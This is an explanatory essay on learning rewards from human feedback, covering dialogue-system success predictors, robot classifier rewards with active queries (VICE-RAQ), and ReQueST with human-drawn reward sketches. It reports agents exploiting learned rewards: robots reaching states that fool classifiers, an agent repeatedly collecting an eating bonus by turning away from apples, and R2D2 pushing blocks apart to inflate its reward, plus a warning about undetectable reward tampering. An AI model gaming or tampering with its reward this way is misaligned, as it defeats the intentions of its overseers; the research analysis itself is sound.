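To obtain 500 usable dialogues, Su and colleagues had to collect about 850 in the 2015 experiments and about 700 in 2016, and discarded 41% and 29% of them. Each discarded call still cost money and took up a user's time.

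The filter also changes the mix of dialogues that the policy learns from. The 2011 rates imply that, out of every 100 dialogues, the user and the scripted check agreed on success in about 51 and on failure in about 20. In another 26 the user reported success but the check returned failure, and in only 3 the reverse happened. The filter therefore keeps 94% of completed tasks but only 43% of incomplete ones. By the scripted check, the success rate is 54% in the full set and 72% in the filtered set. The policy trains on relatively few failures, mostly ones that were obvious to the user.

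Agreement between the two verdicts also doesn't guarantee that they are fair to the system. If the user in the restaurant example had remembered the address just after saying goodbye and rated the dialogue a failure, the verdicts would have matched and the filter would have kept the dialogue. The policy would then have lost 20 points even though it had answered every question correctly.

More basically, the scripted check needs a written goal, which real customers don't supply. The filter can therefore help train a system on paid users before release, but not afterward.

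### A success predictor trained on simulated dialogues

In 2015, Su and colleagues developed a method for scoring a dialogue without knowing the goal. A simulated user asks for every item on its list, so a simulated dialogue meets the assigned goal exactly when the system supplies everything the user requested. The scripted check can label thousands of these dialogues correctly, and a neural network can learn to predict the labels from the course of the conversation.

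The network takes as input a description of each turn, including the user's most likely intention, the system's estimate of what the user wants and the system's action. It never receives the goal. At the end of the dialogue, it outputs a probability of success, and the policy receives the 20 points if that probability is above 0.5. After training on 18,000 dialogues, the network correctly classified more than 93% of new simulated dialogues. If it has learned the intended rule, it should count the call about Cote as a success, because the system answered every request.

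The researchers then trained policies on live calls from paid users, using the network to judge whether each dialogue succeeded, and trained others with the agreement filter for comparison. In the final test, users rated 89.5% of dialogues successful with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with those trained with the filter. With 300 dialogues in each group, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so Su and colleagues are right to claim only that the network did at least as well. The network also used every dialogue and needed no ratings during training.

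The simulated user is the weak point. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018), a longer account of this work, reports that simulated users mostly continued a failing dialogue until the 30-turn limit, while real people hung up when they lost patience. A network trained on simulated failures may therefore not recognise failed dialogues with real people.

Simulators built on large language models still have this problem. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that such simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than people.

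### A reward model that allows for mistaken ratings

In 2016 Su and colleagues went back to asking users, but less often, and used a model that allows for wrong ratings. A neural network first summarises each dialogue as a list of 64 numbers, d. The researchers trained this network without ratings, by having it reconstruct the turns of 8,565 earlier calls from their summaries. A Gaussian process then predicts from d whether the user would call the dialogue a success. This is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a limited number of observations, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

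The model works by assuming that similar dialogues deserve similar scores. Its kernel specifies how strongly the scores of dialogues d and d′ are related:

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

Here p controls how widely scores can vary, and l controls how quickly the relation weakens as dialogues become less alike. The last term, σₙ², represents white noise in the ratings and applies only when a dialogue is compared with itself, although the published formula omits that condition. With this term, two almost identical dialogues can have opposite ratings without a sharp change in the underlying score.

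A simplified version shows the effect. Treat a success as +1 and a failure as −1, and suppose users have rated n nearly identical dialogues, with an average rating of ȳ. The estimated score is then

n p² ȳ / (n p² + σₙ²)

If p² and σₙ² are both 1, a single failure rating gives a score of −0.5 instead of −1. If three similar dialogues then receive success ratings, the score rises to +0.4 despite the one failure rating.

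To decide whether to request a rating, the model calculates the probability of success as

P = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the estimated score, σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system requests a rating if P lies between 1 − λ and λ. At the start λ is 1, so every dialogue leads to a request. Over the first 50 dialogues it falls to 0.85, and from then on the system asks only when P is between 0.15 and 0.85.

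A six-turn dialogue might have an estimated score of 2. If the model was trained on many ratings of similar dialogues and σ² is 1, then P is 0.92, so the system counts the dialogue as a success and gives the policy a reward of 14 without asking the user. If the dialogue is unlike earlier ones and σ² is 8, the same score gives a P of only 0.75. The system then asks the user, whose answer sets the reward at 14 for success or −6 for failure and becomes a new data point for the model.

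### What the 2016 experiment found

Su and colleagues compared four sources for the success verdict by training three policies with each. The table gives the percentage of dialogues that users rated successful at two stages of training, with one standard error.

| Source of the success verdict | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating, used only if the scripted check agrees | 85.0 ± 2.1 | not run |
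| Network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 ± 1.8 | not run |
| User's rating, always used | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The clearest gain was in the number of ratings. The three Gaussian process policies went through 2,550 dialogues and requested 454 ratings, or about 150 each, while the policies trained on every rating needed 850 each. The bottom three rows did not differ significantly up to dialogue 500. After that, the Gaussian process led by 3.8 percentage points (significant at the 5% level), even though the other system was trained on exactly the ratings that the table measures. Su and colleagues attribute the lead to the noise model, but the experiment did not include a Gaussian process without the noise term to confirm this.

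The agreement filter's low score may understate how many tasks its policies completed. The table counts only users' ratings, while the filter trains the policy to satisfy the scripted check as well, and the paper gives no success rates against the assigned goals.

The researchers also compared the Gaussian process's predictions with users' ratings in the 2,096 dialogues where it had not requested a rating. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but users rated 90% of these dialogues successful, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 90%. The Gaussian process recognised only 52% of the 204 dialogues that users rated as failures. The policy therefore received the full 20 points for about 98 failed dialogues. The rule for requesting ratings can't correct these errors, because they occur where the predicted probability of success is above 85%.

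The noise term also doesn't correct a mistake that most users make. At the 2011 rates, users would call 57% of incomplete tasks successes, for an average rating of 0.57 − 0.43 = +0.14. If the model represents those dialogues similarly, their estimated score will be positive however many ratings it collects. That is acceptable if the users forgot to ask for something, since the system served them as well as it could. But if they overlooked a real fault, the model will learn to score dialogues with that fault as successes.

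Unlike the filter, this method could run in a public service, because it needs only ratings, not written goals. But customers may rate differently from paid users. Su and colleagues suspect that paid users inflate their ratings partly because they worry about their pay, whereas customers may do so out of politeness or may hang up without rating. Customers may also want more from a dialogue than completion. The researchers concede that task success may be too simple a reward for many commercial systems. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested software agents on requests adapted to different kinds of user, and simulated users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of the fully successful runs. The Cambridge group had no public service to try the method on, so every caller in its 2015 and 2016 experiments still had an assigned goal.

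## A robot asks whether the state it reached counts as success

In the dialogue experiments, one verdict covered a whole call, but a robot that learns from camera images passes through thousands of states in an hour, too many for a person to judge. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a classifier on pictures of success and used its output as the reward. The robot then showed a user a few dozen of the images it had collected and asked whether each one showed success. These questions were needed because a robot trained on such a classifier tends to learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

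### A classifier as the reward

The classifier is a neural network that takes an image s and estimates the probability that it shows a successful outcome. The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s)

The reward is 0 when the classifier assigns success a probability of 1, about −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. If the probability rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal, the reward increases with partial progress. A neural network's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1 instead, so Singh and colleagues also trained theirs on blended images to make the output change more smoothly. A blend of 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image is labeled 0.7.

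With this set-up, nobody has to write down what success is. In one task the robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The example images showed books in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever slot was closer. In another task it had to drape a cloth over a box, which is hard to describe in a formula. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper to the right position, it went there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

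A classifier also needs examples of failure, and it can be badly wrong about failures unlike the ones it was trained on. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring images, so it tends to find these errors. Stanford's course notes *Reward Learning* describe the learner as moving towards the places where the learned reward may be least reliable. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives an example in which a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moved its arm in an odd way that the training images did not cover, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker.

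Classifiers make mistakes even when no robot is learning to fool them. Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, trained classifiers on five demonstrations per task and tested them with new backgrounds and distracting objects. When the task was to put a ketchup bottle on a tray, a plain convolutional network accepted about 19% of the images that did not show success. Their best network accepted none of them, but the images came from demonstrations, not from a robot that gained reward by fooling the network.

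### Treating visited states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that gets its examples of failure from the robot's own behaviour. The user supplies only examples of success. VICE alternates between updating the policy to collect more reward and retraining the classifier to distinguish the user's examples from the states the policy visits. If the robot finds an image that the classifier wrongly scores as success, the image becomes a training example of failure and its score drops.

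The classifier has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the user's examples, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the learned reward. AIRL, which produced GEM's first reward, uses a similar design. But AIRL needs complete demonstrations, whereas VICE only needs examples of the outcome.

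An obvious worry is that a robot that starts to succeed will have its successes labelled as failures. VICE can tolerate this because successes also appear among the user's examples. As a simplification, leave out the policy term and suppose that the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and visited states. An ideal classifier then scores a state at

D = e / (e + v)

where e is the share of the user's examples that look like this state and v is the share of visited states that do. A state that fools the classifier but resembles none of the examples has e = 0, so its score drops to 0. A real success that is equally common in both sets keeps a score of 0.5.

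VICE can do much better than an ordinary classifier. In his doctoral thesis, *Real World Robot Learning*, Singh (2021) reports results for a simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With a classifier whose failure examples came from random behaviour, the robot ended up 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the goal on average, depending on the version of the objective. With VICE it ended up about 0.6 metres away. An accurate scripted check is not always the best reward to train on. With a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, the robot ended up 1.6 metres away, probably in part because this reward changes less smoothly than VICE's.

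However, these experiments used between 500 and 10,000 examples of success per task. With only a few dozen, VICE can overfit to the images the user supplied. It also discarded its data after each policy update, so it needed millions of steps. Singh and colleagues changed VICE to reuse stored data, which made it practical on a real robot, and used queries to reduce the number of examples it needed.

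### Asking about the highest-scoring state

Their query method is called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). At fixed intervals, RAQ looks through the states visited since the last query and selects the unlabelled one with the highest predicted probability of success:

k = argmax log p(y = 1 | sₜ), over all steps t since the last query

A more common approach is to ask the human about the cases where the model is least certain, as in the Cambridge dialogue experiments, which used a Gaussian process. A classifier's uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5.

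Suppose the robot has visited three states since the last query, with predicted probabilities of success of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.05. Maximum entropy selects the state at 0.52, while RAQ selects the one at 0.97. The state at 0.97 has a reward of −0.03, compared with −0.65 for the state at 0.52, so training pushes the robot towards it. If it is actually a failure, the robot is about to learn the wrong behaviour, and a query about the state at 0.52 would not reveal this.

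Singh and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. First, failures are much easier to find than successes in most tasks, so many uncertain states would be uninformative failures. Second, the classifier only has to avoid giving high scores to failures, and these errors can occur only among high-scoring states. The dialogue results support the second reason, since the Gaussian process's confident mistakes never led to a query.

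Singh and colleagues also report that maximum entropy did not work very well in practice. But their published comparisons include no method that uses it, so it's hard to know how much worse it was. In the introduction, they describe the queries as based on uncertainty estimates, but the algorithm uses a different rule.

RAQ on its own adds every labeled image to the training data, as a success if the user says yes and a failure if the user says no. It learns from only about 0.1% of the states the robot collects. The combined method, VICE-RAQ, also uses the visited states as failures, so it needs the user mainly to supply more examples of success. It adds an image to the success examples if the user says yes, but adds nothing after a no because the image is already among the visited states.

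### What happens to a wrong answer

In VICE-RAQ, the algorithm loses one possible example of success when a person wrongly rejects a successful state. The image stays among the visited states, as it would have if the robot had never asked about it. A false acceptance adds a failure to the success examples, and the algorithm has no step that removes it.

A later correct answer doesn't help much either. If the user mistakenly accepts an image of a mug overhanging its coaster and then rejects a nearly identical image, VICE-RAQ stores only the mistaken acceptance, while RAQ stores both answers. A false rejection does more damage in RAQ, though, because it trains the classifier to give a low score to a real success.

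The formula D = e / (e + v) roughly estimates how serious a false acceptance is. Suppose the user starts with 80 correct images and the robot spends 5% of its time in states where the mug overhangs the coaster.

| Images of an overhanging mug among the success examples | e | Score of an overhanging mug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 81 | 1.2% | 0.20 |
| 10 of 90 | 11% | 0.69 |

A single false acceptance leaves the score low because VICE keeps adding similar visited states as failures, but ten of the same kind push it above one half. An occasional slip is therefore much less dangerous than a flaw the user misses every time. The query rule could also make repeated mistakes more likely, since a false acceptance raises the scores of similar images and the robot asks about the highest-scoring ones.

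### Three simulated tasks

In the simulated experiments, a robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimetres above a table. Each task started with 10 success images. The researchers compared VICE-RAQ with RAQ alone, VICE alone, an ordinary classifier, and a sparse reward that the robot received only when it succeeded. They ran each method with five random seeds.

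VICE-RAQ did best overall. On the door task, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time with every seed, while VICE and RAQ each failed on some seeds. The ordinary classifier and the sparse reward failed on all seeds but one. VICE-RAQ was also clearly ahead on the ball task, where VICE did slightly better than RAQ. Queries mattered less on the mug-pushing task, because VICE solved it with every seed without them.

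Singh and colleagues do not say who or what answered the queries, but it was almost certainly a program. In the instructions they published with their code, a single command launches all five runs of a task. The command sets how often to make a query and doesn't mention a human labeller. The number of queries also makes human answers unlikely. At one query per 1,000 steps, a run of 800,000 steps on the ball task needed about 800 answers, or 8,000 for five runs each of RAQ and VICE-RAQ. The simulator also needed code to detect success for the sparse reward, and the same code could have answered the queries.

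If so, these results show how well VICE-RAQ works with correct answers. Long runs could give quite different results with a person, who might answer some queries wrongly. Suppose 600 of the 800 queries on the ball task showed failures and 200 showed successes, and the person mislabeled 5% of each. The success examples would then include 30 wrong images, along with 190 correct ones and the original 10.

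### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh and colleagues trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The user supplied 80 success images for each task. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours, with 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded in 10 trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Ordinary classifier |
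|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The ordinary classifier failed in all 30 trials, so classifier rewards needed some correction here. The mug task gives the best evidence that the user's answers helped, because VICE and VICE-RAQ differ only in the queries, and 25 answers raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

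VICE-RAQ stores only the images the user accepts, so those answers added at most 25 images to the original 80. The experiments did not test whether VICE would have done as well with 105 images from the start. It might not have, because the accepted images came from the robot's own attempts and may have shown arm positions that the original images lacked.

The differences between RAQ and VICE are less reliable. RAQ did better on the mug and VICE on the book, but the table apparently reflects one training run per method and task, and both methods varied a lot between seeds in simulation. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a policy with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

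Singh and colleagues don't say how many people answered the queries, how often they made mistakes or who judged the final trials. A person probably judged them, since the robot had no sensors to measure success and the tasks included draping a cloth without wrinkles. If the same person answered the queries, the success rates could leave out the errors that matter most, because someone who overlooks a slightly overhanging mug during training will probably overlook it in the test too, and the policy will still score 100%.

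The robot asked a question every two to five minutes, so someone had to stay available but did not have to watch continuously. This is a modest demand in a laboratory but may be less acceptable elsewhere, and Mohtasib and colleagues consider it unclear whether methods that query an expert are practical for end users.

### How the query rule affects human error

The query rule selects the images that the classifier rates most likely to show success. When such an image shows a failure, it may well look like success to a person too, which would make the user more likely to wrongly accept it than a failure picked at random from the robot's experience. This is an inference from how the rule works, and Singh and colleagues report no human error rates that could test it.

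Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 failing states. In 950 of them the mug is nowhere near the coaster, and a person would wrongly accept 1%. The other 50 are near misses in which the mug slightly overhangs the edge, and the person would wrongly accept 40%. On a random sample of failures, the false acceptance rate is about 3%. If 80% of the failures that the robot asks about are near misses, the rate on its queries is about 32%. An experimenter who measured the person's accuracy on a random sample would underestimate the error rate on the robot's queries by a factor of about ten.

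The size of this effect depends on whether the same images fool the classifier and the person. In Singh's example with the green object, the classifier was fooled, but a person could easily see that the object was off the marker, so a query about that image would probably have got the right answer. Mistakes like this seem most likely early in training. Once the classifier has learned to give them low scores, the failures that still score highly are more likely to be near misses, or images in which the camera angle hides the problem, as with a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The user's false acceptance rate may therefore rise during a run even if the user stays just as careful.

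Methods that build their queries from imagined behaviour could have the same problem, since they can search for misleading states that the robot has never visited. Asking about uncertain states might not avoid it either, because borderline cases can be hard for people to judge too.

In the earlier calculation with 100 proposals, 20 of them right, an accepted proposal was right 82% of the time. Suppose the proposals are now states shown to the user, and the false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 20% because the failures are harder to recognise. The user still accepts 18 of the 20 successes but also accepts 16 of the 80 failures, so 18 of the 34 accepted states, or 53%, are real successes. If all 34 were added to 80 correct images, the 16 mistakes would make up 14% of VICE-RAQ's success examples, compared with 4% at the lower error rate.

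The query rule also works in the opposite direction, because high-scoring states are more likely to be real successes. If the rule raised the number of successes from 20 to 50 out of 100, the user would accept 45 successes and 10 failures, so 82% of the accepted states would again be real successes. This should become more common as the robot improves. The risk is probably greatest in the middle of training, when the robot often comes close to the goal but seldom reaches it.

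Since a false rejection does little harm in VICE-RAQ, it would be sensible to double-check only the acceptances. In the example with 20 successes, a second person would have to look at 34 images instead of 100. If that person had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently, 84% of the images that both accepted would be real successes, up from 53% when only one person checks. Shared mistakes would reduce this gain, so it might be better for the second person to look at the table itself, or at an image from another angle.

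## One method, first with simulated users and then with contractors

Singh's robot had to reach a state before it could ask about it. That is fine for a mug near a coaster, but it is a poor way to learn about dangers such as cliffs. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) instead uses a learned model of the environment to generate short clips of hypothetical behaviour, which an oracle labels before the agent acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, where a program supplied every label. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) then tried it with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*.

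These two studies tested one method, first with a program and later with people. Comparing them doesn't isolate the difference people make, because Rahtz and colleagues also changed the environment, the kind of feedback and part of the reward.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

ReQueST starts with two models. One generates plausible starting states, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. ReQueST uses them to search for a useful clip, and the oracle labels every step of it as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST then refits an ensemble (several neural networks that learn from the same labels) and uses it to search for the next clips. The loop ends when the user is satisfied with the learned reward. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, planning ahead with the dynamics model and choosing actions with a high predicted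 reward. Netanyahu and colleagues had their three participants use an adapted ReQueST as the baseline, with only the labels good and neutral.

ReQueST makes clips for each of the search's four aims. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a blog post about the method, describes the clips produced for each aim in a car-racing game after the reward had been trained.

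| What the clip maximises | Why it is useful | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | A label is most informative where the networks disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | It can expose states that the learned reward wrongly scores highly | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Negative predicted reward | It finds states that are probably unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
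| Novelty | It covers states unlike those already labelled | The car stays still |

The clips with the highest predicted reward serve the same purpose as RAQ's queries about high-scoring images, but they can reveal ways to exploit the learned reward before the agent has had a chance to use them.

### Why a person needs realistic clips

A clip can be informative without being physically possible. ReQueST therefore looks for the clip τ that maximises

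J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the clip serves one of the four aims, p(τ) is the probability of the clip according to the two models, and λ sets how much realism counts.

Suppose a car slides off the road in one clip, with J = 1.0 and log p = −2. In another, it jumps from the road to far out on the grass in a single frame, with J = 1.5 and log p = −20. If λ is 0, ReQueST picks the impossible jump. If λ is 0.1, the slide scores 0.8 and the jump −0.5, so ReQueST picks the slide.

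The jump makes no difference to a program that labels each state by looking up whether the car is on the grass, because the program can label any state. It could matter a lot to a person, who has to work out from a video where the car is and what it is doing. The problem is worse if the states are compressed images, because a state to which the models assign very low probability may turn into an unrecognisable picture. There is some reason to prefer realistic clips even with a program, since labels for impossible states may do little to improve the reward's accuracy on states the agent will meet.

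Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0 in a navigation task, so the search ignored realism, and to infinity in the racing game, so every clip had to follow the dynamics model. Leike and Reddy report that the best trade-off between realistic and informative clips varied from task to task. No person watched the clips in these experiments, so the best setting for a simulated user might work badly for a human oracle.

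Rahtz and colleagues searched only over the agent's actions and let the dynamics model produce the frames, which amounts to setting λ to infinity. This made the clips consistent with the model, but the model made mistakes. Apples flickered in and out, and in long clips the scene sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to give a score of 0 if a clip became too blurry to follow, and to treat any apple they weren't sure about as absent. A score of 0 also meant that no apple was in view, so the learned reward could not distinguish clips without apples from clips the contractors couldn't judge.

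### Navigation and racing with a program as the user

A synthetic oracle supplied the labels in all the 2019 experiments, according to the instructions published with the code, *ReQueST* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019).

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat square and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. A learner that only gets feedback on its own experience is unlikely to learn about the trap, because from the lower left it soon reaches the goal and stops exploring. ReQueST can generate an imagined example of the agent in the trap and get feedback on that.

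In Leike and Reddy's published charts, ReQueST's crash rate in the test environment fell from about 90% to around zero as the number of queries grew. The baselines, which learned from random or reward-maximising behaviour, kept crashing in 70% to 90% of episodes. ReQueST reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes, while the baselines' success rate stayed at zero. In the remaining episodes, the ReQueST agent presumably avoided the trap but never reached the goal.

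This advantage depended on the agent starting from a different place in testing than in training. When the starting place was the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. So the result supports using imagined queries for situations that training would otherwise miss, but provides little support for using them elsewhere.

The racing game was a harder test because its states were images. The agent had to visit as many patches of road as possible and stay off the grass. ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

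Reddy and colleagues assume that the user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, and that asking the user takes a lot of time or effort. The program had the knowledge built in, and the second assumption did not matter because asking it took almost no time or effort. The 2019 experiments therefore did not show whether a person could interpret the clips, or how much work labeling them would take.

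### Apples, cliffs and red blocks

For the study with people, Rahtz and colleagues built a 3D arena that the agent sees in first person. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it, and ideally eats all three.

In one variant, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch a pair of red blocks. The distance between these blocks determines the reward a conventional agent would receive, so an agent can push them apart to give itself a high reward for the rest of the episode. Both variants come in three sizes, with the hazards further from the apples in larger arenas.

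Random movement was no longer a good way to train the dynamics model because it would have sent the agent over the edge, so contractors explored the arena instead. Their instructions were to visit many places and move in many ways while avoiding the hazard, rather than to eat as many apples as possible.

| Work | People | Person-hours | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 20 | 160 | 15,000 episodes, about 10 million frames |
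| Judging randomly generated clips | 1 | 8 | 500 curves |
| Judging clips chosen with the first learned reward | 1 | 2 | 200 curves |

About 94% of the human time went into the dynamics model and 6% into judging. These figures seem to be for a single version of the arena. The study used six, each with its own dynamics model, so the whole experiment may have taken around 1,000 person-hours.

The time spent on judging is also uncertain. Rahtz and colleagues put it at about 90 seconds per clip, which would make 17.5 hours for 700 clips, but the hours they list add up to 10. Either total was manageable. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 curves, so collecting fewer might have been enough.

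### Drawing a reward instead of choosing a label

The contractors gave their feedback as reward sketches, which are curves drawn with the mouse under a video. The curve's height at each moment gives the reward for that frame. Each clip was 50 frames long, less than a second of movement, and the contractors could play it forwards and backwards by moving the cursor. The 700 curves produced about 25,000 reward values, far more than 700 yes-or-no answers would have.

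The instructions said exactly how high to draw. On a scale from −10 to 10, a contractor gave 0 if no apple was visible, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 as the agent got closer still and 10 only when it was very close. Getting too close to the edge or a block meant −10 at once, even with an apple nearby. Rahtz and colleagues rescaled the heights to run from −1 to 1 and trained a network to predict them from single frames by minimising

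average of (R(o) − r)²

where o is a frame produced by the dynamics model, R(o) is the learned reward and r is the height the contractor drew.

Even a perfectly fitted curve would have been a bad reward, because its height depends on the distance to the nearest apple and drops to 0 when the apple disappears. The best policy would be to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers added a hand-coded bonus to make the agent eat. The agent gets 100 points when the learned reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple.

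This bonus strongly influences the agent's plans. The agent considers 128 sequences of 100 steps, picks the one with the highest predicted total reward and carries out its first 50 actions before planning again. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's, so a plan can collect at most about 63 points from the curves alone. A bonus in roughly the first 45 steps is worth more than that maximum.

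The agent sometimes exploited it by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and then looking back to collect the bonus again. This could happen even if the contractors made no mistakes. Their instructions required a 0 as soon as the apple was out of view, so a correct curve drops the same way whether the agent has eaten the apple or turned away from it.

The bonus also made small errors harmful. If a contractor draws 6.5 where the instructions call for 7.5, and the network learns this, the predicted reward stays below 0.7 and the agent gets no bonus for eating. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent was sensitive to exact values, which varied from sketch to sketch. They attributed the variation partly to how diligent the contractors were, but mostly to the difficulty of judging distances consistently, especially in blurry clips.

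### What the agents achieved

In the arena with the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent, R2D2, on the true reward of 1 per apple, with a penalty of 1 for falling. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training.

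ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. The trained agent made very few errors. Together, the figures imply that contractors fell at least 45 times in every arena size, or in about 0.3% of 15,000 episodes.

With the red blocks, R2D2 barely attempted the task. It pushed the blocks apart, which made the signal permanently high and hid any reward for eating apples. Only ReQueST could perform the task. Its reward came from the contractors' curves, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and the contractors had given negative scores to frames in which the agent got too close to the blocks.

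This protection works only if people recognise the danger in the clip. Rahtz and colleagues expect them to do so in current practical tasks, but warn that a future system might tamper with its reward in ways people cannot recognise. The method also works better when a task has nearly unsafe states, because people can object to them before harm occurs. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor gives little such warning, because the situation is safe until it lets go.

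For each version of the arena, the researchers trained three networks on one set of sketches and tested each network five times. The results are averages over these 15 runs. Because the runs share the same human data, the spread between them reflects random variation in training and testing, not how much the result would change if someone else drew the curves.

### Why three-way labels failed

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the original feedback format. Contractors labelled a frame as good when the agent ate an apple, unsafe when it was near a hazard, and neutral otherwise. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently.

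The worse result with human labels came mainly from the clips, so it doesn't show that people are worse than programs at giving simple labels. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the network had about 10 examples of success to learn from, and it would have had the same number if a program had labelled every frame correctly.

With curves, every clip with a visible apple provided some information about the task. For example, if the agent turned towards an apple and took two steps, three-way labels marked every frame as neutral, whereas a curve rose from 0 to 2.5 and on towards 5.

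The researchers suspect that labels also hampered the search for better clips in the second round. ReQueST improves a clip by making small changes to the actions that raise the predicted reward. With curves, one step towards an apple raises the prediction a little, but with labels the prediction may stay flat until the agent eats, leaving nothing to guide the search. The researchers could not test this because their label-trained rewards were too poor.

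The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing curves. Rahtz and colleagues also gave the curve-based agent instructions that rewarded partial progress and a bonus for eating, which they did not apply to the baselines. Contractors using a five-position slider might have done as well as those who drew curves, provided the positions measured distance.

### What else changed between the studies

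| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the feedback | Program | Contractors |
| Environment | Flat navigation task and racing game | First-person 3D arena |
| Data for the dynamics model | Random exploration | Human exploration |
| Feedback on each frame or step | Good, neutral or unsafe | A number from −1 to 1 |
| Standard for the feedback | Reward written in code | Written rules about distance and hazards |
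| Choice of clips | Four aims | Random, then highest and lowest predicted reward |
| Reward the agent plans with | Learned reward | Learned reward plus a hand-coded bonus |

The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much performance is lost or gained by using people instead of simulated users. The ReQueST agent missed one apple in three, but the cause could be the contractors' curves, the bonus, the planner or the dynamics model. Rahtz and colleagues mainly suspect the dynamics model.

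The researchers could have made the missing comparison with a program that ran each clip's actions in the real simulator, measured the true distance to the nearest apple and computed the curve from the same rules. Training a second reward on these curves would have given a fair estimate of how much worse the first reward was because humans had judged the clips. The control would have been imperfect, because the program would have used the agent's true position, while the contractor judged a picture that might show an apple in the wrong place.

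The 2022 study is good evidence that ReQueST can work with human data. Contractors could interpret the generated clips well enough to train a useful reward, and they had to do only a modest amount of judging. The study is weaker evidence that people can use the method to convey what they want, because the researchers had already decided how the reward should depend on distance, and the contractors estimated that distance by eye. Their estimates were valuable because a formula can't easily find an apple in raw pixels, but they were closer to measurements than to expressions of what the contractors wanted.

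Some knowledge of the true reward also influenced the choice of the reward network's settings. The network's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how well the agent would do, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings by trying agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world application, where the point is to avoid trying out unsafe agents.

### Correcting the contractors, and what the work was like

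The researchers corrected errors in the contractors' sketches before using them for the final rewards. To find the errors, they trained a small network on all the sketches, checked those it fitted worst and corrected any that were wrong. They then retrained the network and repeated the process until they found no more problems. They do not report how many sketches they changed, so the contractors' error rate is unknown, as it is for the three participants in Watch&Move.

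This procedure is good at catching slips, such as a curve that stays at 0 while the agent walks up to an apple. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that a contractor makes every time. If one person always draws the curve too low when an apple is close, the network learns to do the same, and none of that person's sketches stands out. Since a single contractor drew all the curves in each round, this kind of error could easily have gone unnoticed.

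The falls during exploration had little effect on how safe the final agent was. Rahtz and colleagues removed every episode that contained a safety violation, retrained the dynamics model and had contractors draw new curves for its clips. The new agent was about as safe as the original. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent the falls, and they suggest paying contractors more for being careful. But in a real factory or on a road, even 45 accidents during data collection could be far too many.

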